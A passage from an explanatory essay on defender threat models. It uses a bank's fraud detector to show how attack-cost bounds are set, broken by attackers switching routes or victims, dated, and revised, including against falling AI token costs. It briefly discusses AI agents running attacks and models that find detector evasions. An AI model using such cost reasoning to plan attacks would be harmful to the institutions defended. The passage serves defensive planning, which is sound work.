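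The costs have to be right for that attacker, though. The thief in the earlier example, who needs a code from the victim's phone, can take control of the phone number for $12, but a government that can order the phone company to hand over the code pays nothing. A bank that can't show that every route is beyond a state's reach should assume that some state attacks will succeed, and limit the damage with measures such as caps on transfers and backups that nobody can alter.

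The attacker may also have a different goal. A saboteur who wants to anger the bank's customers could try to get honest payments flagged. A proof that the detector catches every disguised fraud does not cover this attack, so the bank would need a separate threat model for it.

Falling costs also matter for these attackers. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Singh and colleagues gave a beginner a $50 budget, which is about what the fastest break-in to the institute's simulated network cost. If an equally capable model without safeguards became available, a defender could no longer assume that such an attack was too expensive for someone acting out of curiosity.

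### When the defense moves the attacker

A defense can raise the price of one route without making the whole attack more expensive. Pesoli and colleagues describe how prices for ways into phones and browsers multiplied as manufacturers improved security. In 2024, one buyer reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for an unknown flaw in the iPhone. But attackers can switch to stolen passwords, deceptive emails or flaws that a company has failed to fix. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2025 Verizon report in which attackers got in by misusing login details in 22% of breaches, by exploiting a flaw in 20% and by phishing in 16%. Attackers therefore have alternatives, but these figures don't measure how many switched because of a particular defense.

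Attackers can also switch victims. Suppose a typical fraud makes a thief $60 at bank A and $40 at bank B. Bank B assumes that thieves won't attack it for less than $50 profit, because they can do better elsewhere. Bank A then adds a check that costs thieves another $30 per fraud, which cuts their profit there to $30. Bank B is now the better target. Its estimates of costs and gains are still correct, but its claim that nobody will bother to attack is false.

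Bank A may think it has prevented all the fraud it used to suffer, when much of that fraud has moved to a neighboring bank. Bank B could have avoided its mistake by setting the margin at zero, a value that doesn't depend on what thieves can earn elsewhere.

A successful defense can reduce the prices that a bound depends on. If many banks make stolen cards harder to use, dealers will pay less for them. Suppose a bank claims that every card costs a thief at least $3, and the best offer for a card then drops from $6 to $2. A thief who uses the card instead of selling it now gives up only $2, so the bank's claim is no longer true. The bank should check prices again after introducing a defense, especially if other banks have introduced it too.

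### Dating and revising a bound

A bound should carry the date of its oldest price and the date when someone has to review it. When a cost is falling at a steady rate, the defender can estimate how long a claim will last. Xiao and colleagues found that token costs fell by roughly 22% every two months. If the cost of an attack is c₀ today and follows the same trend, after t months it will be

c₀ × 0.78^(t/2)

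The agent that needs $728 for a 40-hour attack would lose $228 today on a target worth $500, but if its cost keeps falling at this rate, the attack breaks even in about three months. If the defender needs two months to put a better defense in place, the cost will fall 22% in that time, so work should start when the cost reaches $500/0.78, or about $641. The cost would fall to that level in only one month.

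If the trend holds, three months is an optimistic estimate, because $728 is the cost of one known agent and somebody may already have a cheaper one. The trend comes from one company's models on one kind of task, so it may not apply to other attacks. The calculation is most useful for choosing a review date, and a yearly review would be too slow here.

A sudden discovery doesn't follow a trend, so the defender also needs to decide in advance which events will trigger a review. The bank's list might look like this, with invented thresholds.

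| What the bank assumes | What it monitors | What triggers a revision |
|---|---|---|
| A card costs the thief at least $3 | Retail prices and dealers' offers, every week | Either falls below $4 |
| No card makes more than three payments | Confirmed frauds on each card | A card makes a fourth payment |
| The thief has to alter the payment | How each confirmed fraud got through | One got through in another way |
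| Finding a change that works takes skill | Tests with the cheapest capable models, after each major release | A model finds one without expert help |
| The bank's encryption is too expensive to break | Announcements by standards bodies and security agencies | An agency advises replacing it |

The $4 threshold is above the $3 bound to give the bank time to act. The $1 bound doesn't depend on the fourth assumption because it prices skill at zero, but any higher bound that counts the thief's labor would depend on it.

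Some events should prompt every defender to check their lower bound. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* describes the progress of advanced AI models as changing "the risk calculus for all organisations", and the agency has advised companies to re-examine their threat assessments.

The bank should also write down who makes the decision and what happens next. When a trigger occurs, that person withdraws the old claim, lowers the price and runs the exact search again. One confirmed attack below the bound disproves it, even if many other thieves paid more. Without a rule, people who have already called the detector secure will be tempted to explain away a cheap attack as a special case.

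Raising a bound should take longer than lowering it. If the best offer for a card rises from $6 to $12 after the police close a marketplace, the bank should wait to see whether the price stays at $12 and thieves still hold cards they can't sell. Waiting may cause some false alarms, but raising the bound too early could leave the bank vulnerable to thieves whose costs haven't changed.
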